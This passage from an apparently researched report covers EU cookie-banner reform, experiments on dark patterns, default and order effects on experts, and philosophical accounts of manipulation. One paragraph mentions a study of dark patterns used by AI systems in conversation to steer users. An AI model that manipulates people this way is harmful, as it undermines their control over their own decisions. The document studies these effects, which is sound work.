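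An earlier proposal, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, would move the rules on personal data stored on devices into the GDPR, so that websites no longer have to apply two laws, according to Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe*. Consent would remain the main condition for reading data on a person's device. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists three aims for cookie banners: fewer of them, a one-click choice, and preferences that people can save centrally in their browser. *Understanding the Digital Omnibus*, from consentmanager, another seller of consent software, adds that sites would have to offer "accept" and "reject" equally and could not keep asking people who had refused.

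One-click refusal would remove the friction that had the largest effect in the experiments. A rule requiring buttons of the same colour would probably do little by itself. Saving a choice in the browser would also spare people the time they spend on banners, about seven seconds each in the study by Farronato and colleagues.

In the January 2026 version of that study, the best banner design was worth about $0.60 a week more to each user than current American practice. It showed every option and treated closing the banner as acceptance, a default that EU law would not allow. A single choice in the browser was worth $3.70 a week more than even a version of that banner whose default everyone understood. The advantage is smaller in the May 2026 version, listed by Farronato and colleagues, where the benefit of browser controls is two and a half times that of banning manipulative designs.

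Browser settings have done better than the alternatives in each version, but the size of the benefit depends on the model. The January estimate values people's time at their hourly wage and excludes effects on other people, such as what a company can infer about one person from another's data. A browser setting's default would also affect every website at once.

Lawyers and lobbyists doubt that the Digital Omnibus will remove many banners. Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, think that its exemptions from consent are too narrow. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* reported in February 2026 that privacy advocates and business groups were pushing for opposing changes to the proposal, as in the disputes that stalled earlier attempts at reform.

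## Mild dark patterns that work without backlash

A dark pattern could cost a company more than it brings in if it drives annoyed customers away. In two experiments on American adults, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that aggressive dark patterns made people angry, but mild ones more than doubled sign-ups for a service of doubtful value and provoked hardly any anger.

### The identity-theft plan

The first experiment looked like a 15-minute survey about privacy. The participants, a large sample weighted to match the US census, spent the first ten minutes describing themselves and their attitudes to privacy. After a short wait, supposedly to calculate their "privacy propensity score", the researchers told all of them that an algorithm had found them unusually concerned about privacy. They also claimed to have identified each person from details such as their phone number and signed them up for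 a data protection plan with the country's largest identity-theft protection company. After a free trial, the plan would charge a monthly fee until they cancelled. The plan did not exist, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

Everyone heard the same story, but three randomly chosen groups saw different screens when they came to accept or decline the plan:

- The control group had a plain choice between accepting and declining.
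- The mild group saw a ticked box labelled "Accept and Continue (Recommended)" and an alternative labelled "Other options". Anyone who picked "Other options" then had to choose between accepting after all and the sentence "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history".
- The aggressive group saw the same two screens, then up to three pages about identity theft with ten-second countdowns. People who still declined had to confirm their decision on a last screen, where "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

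The mild version combined a default, a recommendation, an extra click and confirmshaming. It contained no false claims about the plan apart from the story that all three groups heard. The table shows how the groups reacted in Luguri and Strahilevitz's study.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
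| Quit the survey | n/a | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Average mood (higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Felt free to refuse (7 is perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

If people who quit count as refusing, the mild screens raised acceptance by 14 percentage points with almost no change in mood or anger. The aggressive screens raised it another 12 points, but one person in nine quit and the share who expressed anger doubled. People in the mild group still felt slightly less free to refuse.

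A company that counted only immediate sales would still pick the aggressive version, but one that wanted to keep its customers might prefer the mild version. Luguri and Strahilevitz consider mild dark patterns more insidious for this reason. If customers don't punish a company for using them, competition gives it little reason to stop.

### Single patterns, price and education

Because the mild version combined several patterns, the first experiment could not show which ones worked. In the second, 3,777 adults received an offer of a free month of data protection, with zero to three dark patterns added at random. Some changed the text of the offer, and others changed the buttons.

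Among the changes to the text, hiding the price raised acceptance the most. Participants read that they would get a free month and that terms and conditions applied, while the monthly price appeared at the bottom of the page in small grey type. Social proof, a statement that 1,657 other participants had accepted, was the next most effective, followed by confirmshaming. A warning that only three trial memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds did not raise acceptance. Among the changes to the buttons, preselecting "Accept" and replacing "Decline" with "Other options" both raised acceptance, but the word "recommended" made little difference.

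The false scarcity message therefore had no effect, while the accurate small print had the largest effect. This doesn't show that truthful patterns are stronger in general, because the invented social proof also worked. The hidden price is also a borderline case for a ban on lying. In a 2022 presentation, Strahilevitz listed hidden information among the patterns that usually involve fraud, and only obstruction and nagging (repeated requests) among those that rarely or never do.

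The researchers also varied the price after the free month. At $8.99 a month, 19.8 percent of people accepted the plan, compared with 17.3 percent at $38.99, a difference that was not statistically significant. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that dark patterns affect acceptance far more than price does. The free month weakens this comparison, because nearly three quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel before paying much. Luguri and Strahilevitz point out that people probably cancel less often than they expect to, but people who plan to cancel still have little reason to care about the price, and those who overlooked the small print could not react to it at all.

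Less educated people reacted more strongly to the dark patterns, as these acceptance rates from the second experiment show.

| Education | No dark pattern | Dark pattern | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 |
| Some college or associate's degree | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 |

Even with dark patterns, the least educated group was the least likely to accept the plan. It was more susceptible only in that its acceptance rate started much lower and rose more. In the first experiment, after adjusting for income and other characteristics, education made a significant difference with the mild screens but not with the aggressive ones.

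Later research casts doubt on how far this applies elsewhere. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that dark patterns affect every group, and only weak evidence that income, education or age matters much. Their experiment used a mock trading platform that sold a financial product, so their result may differ from the earlier one because of the product, the patterns or the people. Even so, a degree may not offer much protection.

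### Why a lack of complaints is weak evidence

In the first experiment, the dark patterns worsened the mood of people who declined the plan. The dark patterns did not affect the mood of those who accepted it, or their willingness to take part in another study. A company that judged such a design by its complaints would hear mostly from people who had resisted it.

People who accepted the plan after seeing the mild screens may not know that the design changed their decision. About 25 of every 100 people who saw those screens accepted, while about 11 would have accepted a plain offer. None of the 25 had seen the plain offer, so they couldn't tell whether they would have declined it, and each could reasonably believe that they had simply wanted the plan.

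Half the participants in the second experiment had to answer an extra question, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of them answered yes, which meant accepting the data protection plan, but only half of those who accepted it said afterwards that they had. The rest had signed up by mistake and had no reason to complain before a bill arrived.

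Mood was also a poor guide to which patterns worked. Participants who saw either the hidden price or the false scarcity message were in a better mood than the control group, but of the two, only the hidden price raised acceptance, and it did so by a great deal. A design could therefore get good reviews whether or not it steers people. The reliable way to find out if it does is to compare people's choices with those made on a neutral screen.

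People may object to a design only after somebody draws their attention to it. Machuletz (2019) studied a consent dialog with a highlighted default button. When reminded of their choice, the people who had used it regretted that choice more often than a control group did, and found the dialog more deceptive. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) surveyed 98 people after showing them examples of dark patterns in cars. About 82 percent intended to read consent screens more carefully in future, and 71 percent of these people said they now trusted carmakers less. These answers may overstate how much people minded, because a reminder or a set of bad examples can itself suggest that there is something to regret. But they do show that people can be unhappy with a design without having complained about it.

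### Recognising a pattern and resisting it

Opponents of regulation have argued that motivated consumers can protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* They built a realistic streaming service with real film titles and asked people to sign up as if testing it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns: Can Consumers Break Out?*, sign-up included six privacy choices, such as whether to allow personalised adverts. The researchers told half the participants to protect their privacy as much as possible, and the other half chose as they normally would.

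*Designed to Deceive*, from University of Chicago Computer Science, describes an experiment in which some people saw neutral screens and others saw dark patterns: preselected options, confusing wording, less prominent information, extra clicks for refusing, or nagging to reconsider after they had refused. Telling people to protect their privacy gave them some protection, but the dark patterns still led many of them to give up data.

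The participants in this test knew their goal, and Kugler and colleagues report that they understood it, whereas real customers usually have something else in mind, such as watching a film. But the results also show that people can sometimes protect themselves. When an option to forbid the sale of their data was visible, a large majority used it, and a substantial minority got past dark patterns to do so.

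Knowing about dark patterns may help even less than having a goal. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 British adults. The researchers showed each person ten screens based on real services, nine of which contained dark patterns, for between 10 and 40 seconds each. Participants then described any element that might influence them. After explaining the patterns, the researchers asked participants to rate whether each design was likely to influence them and whether it was acceptable, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

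Most participants identified the pattern on at least five of the nine screens, but recognition varied widely, as four examples show.

| Design | Fully recognised by | Likely to influence me | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand or limited time | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Confirmshaming | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Video that plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Bundled and forced consent | 14% | 0.36 | −0.64 |

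People easily spotted both confirmshaming and messages about high demand, but expected only the demand messages to influence them. They rated autoplay video as both the most influential and the most acceptable of the nine designs, which is another reason not to expect people to complain about the designs that influence them most. Participants who spotted more patterns thought they were slightly less likely to give in, while general awareness of online manipulation made little difference.

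These ratings are predictions and may be inaccurate. Participants rated confirmshaming as unlikely to influence them, yet it raised acceptance in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment. People also worried more about how manipulative designs affect others than about how the designs affect them, so they may underestimate their own susceptibility. They probably recognize manipulation less often in everyday use than they did in the survey, where they were told to look for it.

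Behaviour can also change without a change in awareness. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of dark patterns in conversations with AI systems, a well-timed intervention made people comply less often, but they did not report noticing the patterns more. Those who trusted AI more tended to comply more and notice less. These correlations were modest, and the researchers measured trust only after the conversation, so the conversation itself may have affected it.

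### Would the effects survive a real payment?

Luguri and Strahilevitz gave participants reason to believe they would have to pay, but never asked for money. Some may have doubted that a survey could sign them up for anything, which could also explain why more than quadrupling the price made so little difference. In Zac and colleagues' experiment, dark patterns still affected decisions when buyers had to pay immediately, but fewer people went through with the purchase. Sign-up rates in a survey therefore probably overstate sales to new customers.

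The setting could distort the measure of backlash too. People who answer online surveys for a reward may click through quickly and tolerate more annoyance than ordinary shoppers would. Luguri and Strahilevitz also asked about mood within minutes of the decision, before anyone could have received an unwanted bill. Their results show that mild dark patterns cause little immediate anger, but not whether customers would leave, complain or warn their friends three months later. Both experiments also used the same kind of product, which many people know little about and may find hard to value.

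A higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that people chose badly, since some might benefit from data protection. To address this, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *The transaction test*, first asked 7,430 people in six EU countries how much they valued data protection. The researchers then offered them a choice between two entertainment packages, one of which was cheaper but came with the sale of the customer's data. The discount was always €2.50 less than the person's valuation, so someone who valued data protection at €4 could save only €1.50 by giving it up. Participants earned more if they chose in line with their valuation.

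On a neutral screen, 38 percent of people contradicted their own valuation, compared with 47 percent on screens with dark patterns. Hiding the terms had the largest effect, an increase of 12 points, and asking people to confirm their choice did not help. The high rate on the neutral screen suggests the valuations were rough, but rough valuations can't explain the increase on the other screens, because the researchers assigned people to screens at random. In a second experiment, an emotive design with a coloured button increased inconsistent choices by 18 points when it promoted the worse package and reduced them by 15 points when it promoted the better one.

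The drop in purchases that Zac and colleagues observed matters less to companies that already have a customer's card details, since one click can complete the sale. It matters even less to the imaginary newspaper, because the reader has already paid once by the time the ticked renewal box takes effect, and the next payment requires no click.

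## How defaults and order affect physicians and other experts

Education gives people little protection against dark patterns, and mechanics' judgments of shortened fault trees suggest that knowing the subject of a decision often doesn't give them more. Physicians provide much better evidence, because they order drugs and tests through software that fills in some choices for them and records the result. People who approve an AI agent's actions are in a similar position. Physicians, economists and philosophers are all susceptible to defaults or order within their own fields, although physicians do override a default when they have a specific reason to.

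### Defaults in electronic prescribing

In January 2012, the University of Pennsylvania changed the prescribing software for its internal medicine clinics. Before the change, doctors who searched for a brand-name drug saw brand names followed by their generic equivalents, which are usually cheaper. Afterward, they saw only generics and had to open another tab to find the brand names. *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) compares these doctors with family medicine doctors whose software stayed the same. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points more in internal medicine. The difference was 10.5 points for beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, but a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for a group of stomach drugs.

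In November 2014 the university's whole health system introduced a stronger default, which Mitesh Patel and colleagues evaluated in *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016). Doctors could still order a brand-name drug, but the software substituted the generic unless they ticked a box labelled "dispense as written". Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, reports that generic prescribing for ten common conditions immediately rose from 75 to 98 percent. Under the first design, doctors could prescribe a familiar brand just by finding it, but now those who selected it out of habit, without ticking the box, prescribed the generic.

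Other researchers have studied default prescription quantities. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, followed two emergency departments that switched to new software. Doctors had to enter the number of opioid tablets in the old software, while the new software listed 10 tablets first. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, ran a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx. Half the sites got a default of 10 tablets, and the rest kept their old setting, which was usually 30 or blank. In 2025, *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* examined the effect of making a 90-day supply the default for statins, which lower cholesterol, using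 prescriptions for a thyroid drug as the comparison.

| New default | Outcome | Before | After | Change relative to comparison, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only generics on the first screen | Generic prescriptions | 75–80% | n/a | +5.4 |
| Generic unless the doctor ticks a box | Generic prescriptions | 75% | 98% | No comparison group |
| 10 opioid tablets, two emergency departments | Prescriptions for exactly 10 | 20.6% | 43.3% | +27.8 |
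| 10 opioid tablets, Bronx trial | Prescriptions for 10 or fewer | 38.3% | 54.1% | +7.6 |
| 90-day supply of statins | Prescriptions for 90 days | 70.7% | 91.7% | +20.3 |

In the Bronx trial, small prescriptions also became more common at the sites that kept their old settings, rising from 28.4 to 36.0 percent, so a simple before-and-after study would have made the default's effect look about twice as large as it was. The new default cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets, a modest change given how far the preset number had fallen at many sites.

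A default can also draw choices from both above and below it. In the study by Delgado and colleagues, prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets more than doubled, but the average number of tablets did not change. Doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for 11 to 20 tablets, but also fewer for fewer than 10. Prescriptions for more than 20 tablets became slightly more common, and half of these were for exactly 28, the number preset on another screen, compared with only 4 percent before the switch.

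Physician's Weekly describes an experiment that randomly varied the default number of opioid tablets in two other emergency departments, where 104 professionals wrote 4,320 prescriptions. Each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, so raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets. The prescribers were using their own judgment, but the preset number influenced it.

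This influence doesn't seem to fade as doctors get used to a default. In the Bronx, the effect on small prescriptions grew by 2 points after the first six months. Penn Medicine's rate of generic prescribing was still high two and a half years later.

However, the influence can disappear as soon as somebody removes the default. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, describes a hospital that made a platelet count the default after a blood transfusion. The share of patients for whom doctors ordered the test rose from 7 percent to 59.4 percent, then fell to 7.5 percent when the hospital reversed the default. Presumably, either many patients had been missing a useful test before the change, or many had a test they didn't need while the default was in place.

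None of these studies gave physicians and lay people the same default, so they can't show which group is more susceptible. The effects measured against a comparison group range from about 5 to 28 points, while the average across studies of defaults in general is about 27. The decisions are too different to compare closely, but defaults clearly affected the physicians.

### Adding, grouping and removing treatments

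The choice and arrangement of listed treatments also affect experts' decisions. For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed written cases to Canadian family physicians, and 287 replied. One case described a patient with hip osteoarthritis whom the physician was about to refer to a surgeon. Some physicians could either make the referral alone or also start the patient on a new drug. Others had the same choice but with two possible drugs.

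When one drug was available, 72 percent of physicians prescribed it, but when two were available, only 53 percent prescribed either. The share who referred the patient without prescribing a drug therefore rose from 28 to 47 percent, although nothing about that option had changed. This breaks the rule of regularity, as a successful decoy does. Redelmeier and Shafir suggested that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and so prescribed neither. They found similar results among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery, and among legislators deciding about hospital closures.

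Later studies have not supported the drug result. Roswarski repeated the osteoarthritis case in *Human decision-making in medicine*, as part of a study of 190 physicians, and found no difference between one drug and two. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomised trial with 402 American physicians. Collins (2025), a co-author of that trial, compares the two findings in *More options, more action*.

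Altinger and colleagues used an updated version of the hip case and a second case about a patient with back pain who wanted more opioid tablets. In the second, an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. In both cases, adding alternatives made physicians more likely to change the original plan.

| Case | Changed the plan, one alternative | Changed the plan, two or more alternatives |
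|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |

Random clicking can't easily explain the result. Physicians who picked at random would have chosen an alternative 67 percent of the time when there were two, and 80 percent of the time when there were four. In the back pain case, physicians chose an alternative 55.2 percent of the time, whether there were two or four.

The new result could arise without any error, since a second drug may appeal to a physician who dislikes the first. But Altinger and colleagues chose drugs with similar risks and benefits. They suggest that listing several drugs of one kind may make that kind more noticeable and imply that it is recommended. They also think the older result may have differed because physicians now know more about treating hip osteoarthritis, or because the older study was less carefully designed. Both studies used imaginary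 patients, so neither establishes what an extra option does in a busy clinic.

Grouping can matter even when the number of treatments stays the same. In a 2015 experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, cited by Altinger and colleagues, physicians who saw the aggressive treatments grouped on a single line and the preferred treatments listed individually were 11 percentage points less likely than the others to choose an aggressive treatment. This fits the idea that people start by giving each line on a list an equal share. This experiment also used written cases, but a hospital could easily arrange a real order form the same way.

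Taking an option off a form can have a much larger effect. Doctors at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a British hospital, prescribed intravenous fluids from a template that included starch. In April 2009 the hospital removed starch from the template but left it available elsewhere in the software. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) reports that average use fell from 480 to 21 millilitres per patient. The doctors knew that starch existed, and many presumably knew where to find it. However, they had already intended to use less of it, and the study had no comparison hospital, so the new template may not have caused the whole fall.

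### The order of clinical information and research papers

In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), George Bergus and colleagues tested whether the order in which physicians receive information about a patient affects a familiar diagnosis. They sent 400 randomly selected family physicians a short case about a young woman with painful urination, and 315 returned usable answers. One group read her history and physical examination results first, and the other group read them last.

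Two groups of physicians read the same facts about a patient in different orders. Those who read the history and examination first put the probability of a urinary tract infection at 50.9 percent on average, while those who read them last put it at 59.1 percent. *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* attributes the gap to physicians giving the history and examination more weight when they came last. The difference may not change the treatment of most patients, but it could matter when a physician is undecided.

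*Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (Chapman, Bergus and Elstein, 1996) had earlier found a similar recency effect among both more and less experienced physicians. In that experiment, the effect appeared whether physicians gave one estimate at the end or a new estimate after each piece of information.

Order can also affect what experts read. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sends a weekly email listing new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Staff listed the papers in order of the numbers assigned to them during processing. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that a paper's place was unrelated to signs of quality such as a highly cited author, so they could treat the order as random.

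The first paper listed in the email got about 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations than it otherwise would have. The last paper also got more views and downloads. The citation figure is the least certain, and the true increase could be close to zero. If the figure is right, a paper's position in one email affected which research economists built on, probably without their noticing.

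To check whether this was just careless reading by non-experts, Feenberg and colleagues looked separately at subscribers with university email addresses. Being listed first raised views by about 28 percent among them, compared with 34 percent among all subscribers in the same type of analysis. The gap is small and could be chance. Economists may be very good at judging papers, but they can only use that skill on the ones they open.

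### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers about as much as other academics, even though philosophers should be hard to influence through order or wording, especially on thought experiments they have taught for years. They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

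One pair of dilemmas involved a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In the first, somebody can save them by flipping a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the second, somebody can save them by pushing a hiker into its path. Participants rated each action from extremely good to extremely bad.

Among all participants, 24 percent gave both actions the same rating when the switch case came first, compared with 45 percent when the pushing case came first. Opinions about pushing changed little, but people judged flipping the switch more harshly if they had just considered pushing someone. Here an earlier question changed the answer to a later one, unlike the order effect on a ballot, where people choose the first item on a list.

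Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable difference between philosophers and other academics in the size of the order effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two actions equally varied by 30 percentage points with the order, compared with 10 points among the other philosophers. These figures include a version in which a trapdoor replaces the push. There were only 99 specialists, so the difference between the groups could be chance, but there is no sign that specialising in ethics protects against the effect.

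Another test described the same outcome in two accurate ways. Participants imagined a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people and chose between a certain result and a gamble, such as saving 200 of 800 people for certain or taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die.

| Group | Chose the gamble, "die" wording | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Difference in points |
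|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 |

The philosophers' larger gap was not statistically significant. Other experts have done no better on this kind of problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the wording than students and other adults. They also cite a review of many studies, which found no significant difference between types of participant.

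A possible defence is that the experts read the options sensibly. David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain plan look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whenever people read it, but its effect was weaker in the second problem, after participants had seen the other wording. Experts on such puzzles should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

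The effect of order on the principles experts endorse is less certain. Under the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed this doctrine when the switch case came first and 46 percent when it came second. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, so order made no detectable difference. Influencing an expert's answer to one question may be easier than changing the principle behind it.

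### What protects experts

Physicians seem most likely to override a default when they have a reason to prefer another option. Penn Medicine made generic drugs a strong default, and physicians had to tick a box to request the brand name. They did so only about 2 percent of the time for most drugs, but 22 percent of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug, because its hormone levels differ from those of the generic version. They may therefore have accepted other generics partly because they reasonably thought the choice was unimportant.

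About 40 percent of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the boxcar dilemmas and the doctrine of double effect, but order affected them just as much as the others. People's reports that they have settled opinions may therefore be poor evidence that they do. The Synthroid result is more convincing because the physicians showed their preference by acting on it.

Defaults also have little effect on people whose usual choice already matches the default. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* found a clear effect at a site where few prescriptions had followed national recommendations, but a smaller effect that was not statistically significant at a site where most already did.

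Seniority protects physicians from the influence of defaults less than one might expect. In the first study of generics, the results for fully qualified physicians resembled those for the whole group. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* that opioid prescribing fell among trainees, senior physicians and other practitioners after an emergency department removed a default quantity. The study covered one hospital for eight months and had no comparison group, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

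The evidence on whether more time reduces these effects is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of their participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider other versions of each case. They took about twice as long, but order and wording influenced them just as much. The advantage of being first in the NBER email was smaller in July and August, when academics may be less busy, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. More time may help people look further down a list but not help them judge what they have already read.

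There is less evidence on feedback and colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recommend training based on feedback, but did not test it. Prescribers may get little such feedback in ordinary work, since a doctor who prescribes too many tablets seldom hears about the unused ones. In remarks published by the Stanford University News Service, Redelmeier and Shafir called the effects they studied "often mild and by no means rampant" in medicine, partly because physicians can consult colleagues and the medical literature.

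In September 2015, the NBER began randomising the order of papers in each individual announcement, a remedy that did not depend on its readers' expertise. Economists may still favour whichever paper comes first, but if different readers see different orders, no single paper gets all the benefit of being listed first.

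## When steering without a false claim counts as manipulation

Measuring how far a truthful design changes people's choices doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide, and four cases help to compare them, none of which contains a false claim:

- A school cafeteria serves salad with lunch unless a pupil asks for chips, and doesn't mention why.
- A second cafeteria does the same under a sign that reads "We serve salad unless you ask for chips, because we want you to eat more vegetables".
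- The imaginary newspaper's cookie banner has "Accept all" on its first page and "Reject all" on its second.
- The newspaper's website leaves out the $5 weekend plan, which it sells only by phone.

Most people would probably object more to the banner and the missing plan than to the salad, but explaining why is harder than it looks.

### The inevitability argument

The best-known defence of nudges is that the food has to go somewhere. In steps, the argument runs:

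1. Every choice comes with some presentation, which will influence people whatever it is.
2. Nobody does wrong by doing what they cannot avoid.
3. So choosing a presentation is not wrong.

Thaler and Sunstein used the first premise to dismiss many objections to nudging. Sunstein's *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015) applies it to shops, menus and websites.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, but it doesn't have to choose the arrangement for its effect on what people eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Critics also object that designers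 who shape choices on purpose substitute their own judgment for the chooser's. Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (2022) describes this objection and disputes it.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, accept that the usual argument fails, but defend a narrower one. They imagine Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can predict roughly what customers will eat under every available layout, including the current one. They compare her with Naïve Bill, who has learned a single trick. A customer can fairly complain that Bill could have left his trick untried. Carolyn has no such option, because whatever she does, even nothing, she is deciding what people are likely to eat.

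Suppose Carolyn loses her job after a protest, and untrained staff recreate her layout by accident. James, an equally expert manager, then takes over, sees what the layout will do, and happily leaves it in place. If Carolyn was guilty of manipulation, James seems to be too.

One reply is that Carolyn could randomise the layout. Ivanković and Moles concede that this is sometimes possible, but say someone must first rule out harmful layouts, such as one that promotes iron-supplemented food to people whose bodies store too much iron. They ask why a manager who has gone that far shouldn't also rule out the useless ones. But randomising is more reasonable than the cafeteria example suggests. It worked well enough for the NBER's emails, where no order of papers was dangerous and nobody had a good reason to prefer one paper.

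The narrower argument doesn't excuse the cookie banner, because Ivanković and Moles mean it to be neutral about which way a design should steer people. A newspaper that has tested several banners is in Carolyn's position. It can't be blamed for knowing what each version does, but it is responsible for the version it picked. It also can't excuse itself by saying it didn't intend the effect, because Ivanković and Moles argue that the difference between foreseeing and intending an effect matters much less when an expert can reliably foresee it. This helps with dark patterns that emerge from A/B tests, since a firm that has read the results knows what effect its chosen design is likely to have.

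### Hidden influence

If only some choices of presentation are acceptable, we need a way to tell which. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

Susser and colleagues give the example of a martini lover who ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of her, she knows what they are doing and can treat it like any other temptation. Other friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking, and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. The researchers say these friends have manipulated her, even if the articles are accurate and she agrees that she shouldn't drink.

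A visible message can have a hidden purpose. Anyone can guess why a cigarette packet carries a graphic health warning. But if the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota, which truthfully told residents that 90 percent of them paid their taxes. The researchers think the state's purpose in doing so may have been hidden.

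One difficulty is that people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to an open guilt trip was either coerced, if they couldn't resist, or persuaded by a bad reason. This is consistent, but it means confirmshaming isn't manipulation, since everyone can see the insult on the link. Other philosophers treat pressure as its own form of manipulation, somewhere between persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. On that view, an openly tedious cancellation process can be manipulative too.

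### Corrupted reasoning

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers very little. It would include a subliminal advert that made people buy cola, if such adverts worked, but not a guilt trip, since the target still deliberates. A looser reading would include dressing up for an interview, which gives the employer little evidence about how the candidate will look or behave on an ordinary day, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

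Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" contains an implicit moral judgment. For instance, Sunstein accepts that police might be justified in manipulating a kidnapper. But if they were justified, they presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they ought to have, so by his definition they would not have manipulated the kidnapper at all.

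The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a more specific test in 1996. On his account, manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of a standard. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the decision. Noggle applies these standards using the influencer's own view of what is true or important, so a cafeteria manager who sincerely thinks vegetables matter isn't manipulating anyone by making them prominent. Anne Barnhill, who otherwise follows Noggle closely, looks instead at whether the result is likely to be against the influenced person's interests.

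Noggle's test explains what is wrong with the banner better than the idea of hidden influence does. The newspaper is trying to keep visitors' attention off the "Reject all" option, which it knows many of them would consider important. The button isn't exactly hidden, since a link leads to it.

### Interference with autonomy

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) base their argument on autonomy, which they describe as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their comparison between a seat-belt law and a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. If the flashes worked, they could be the greater threat to liberty in the broad sense. A driver who grudgingly buckles up has still decided to obey the law, while the viewer has lost some control over the decision to brush.

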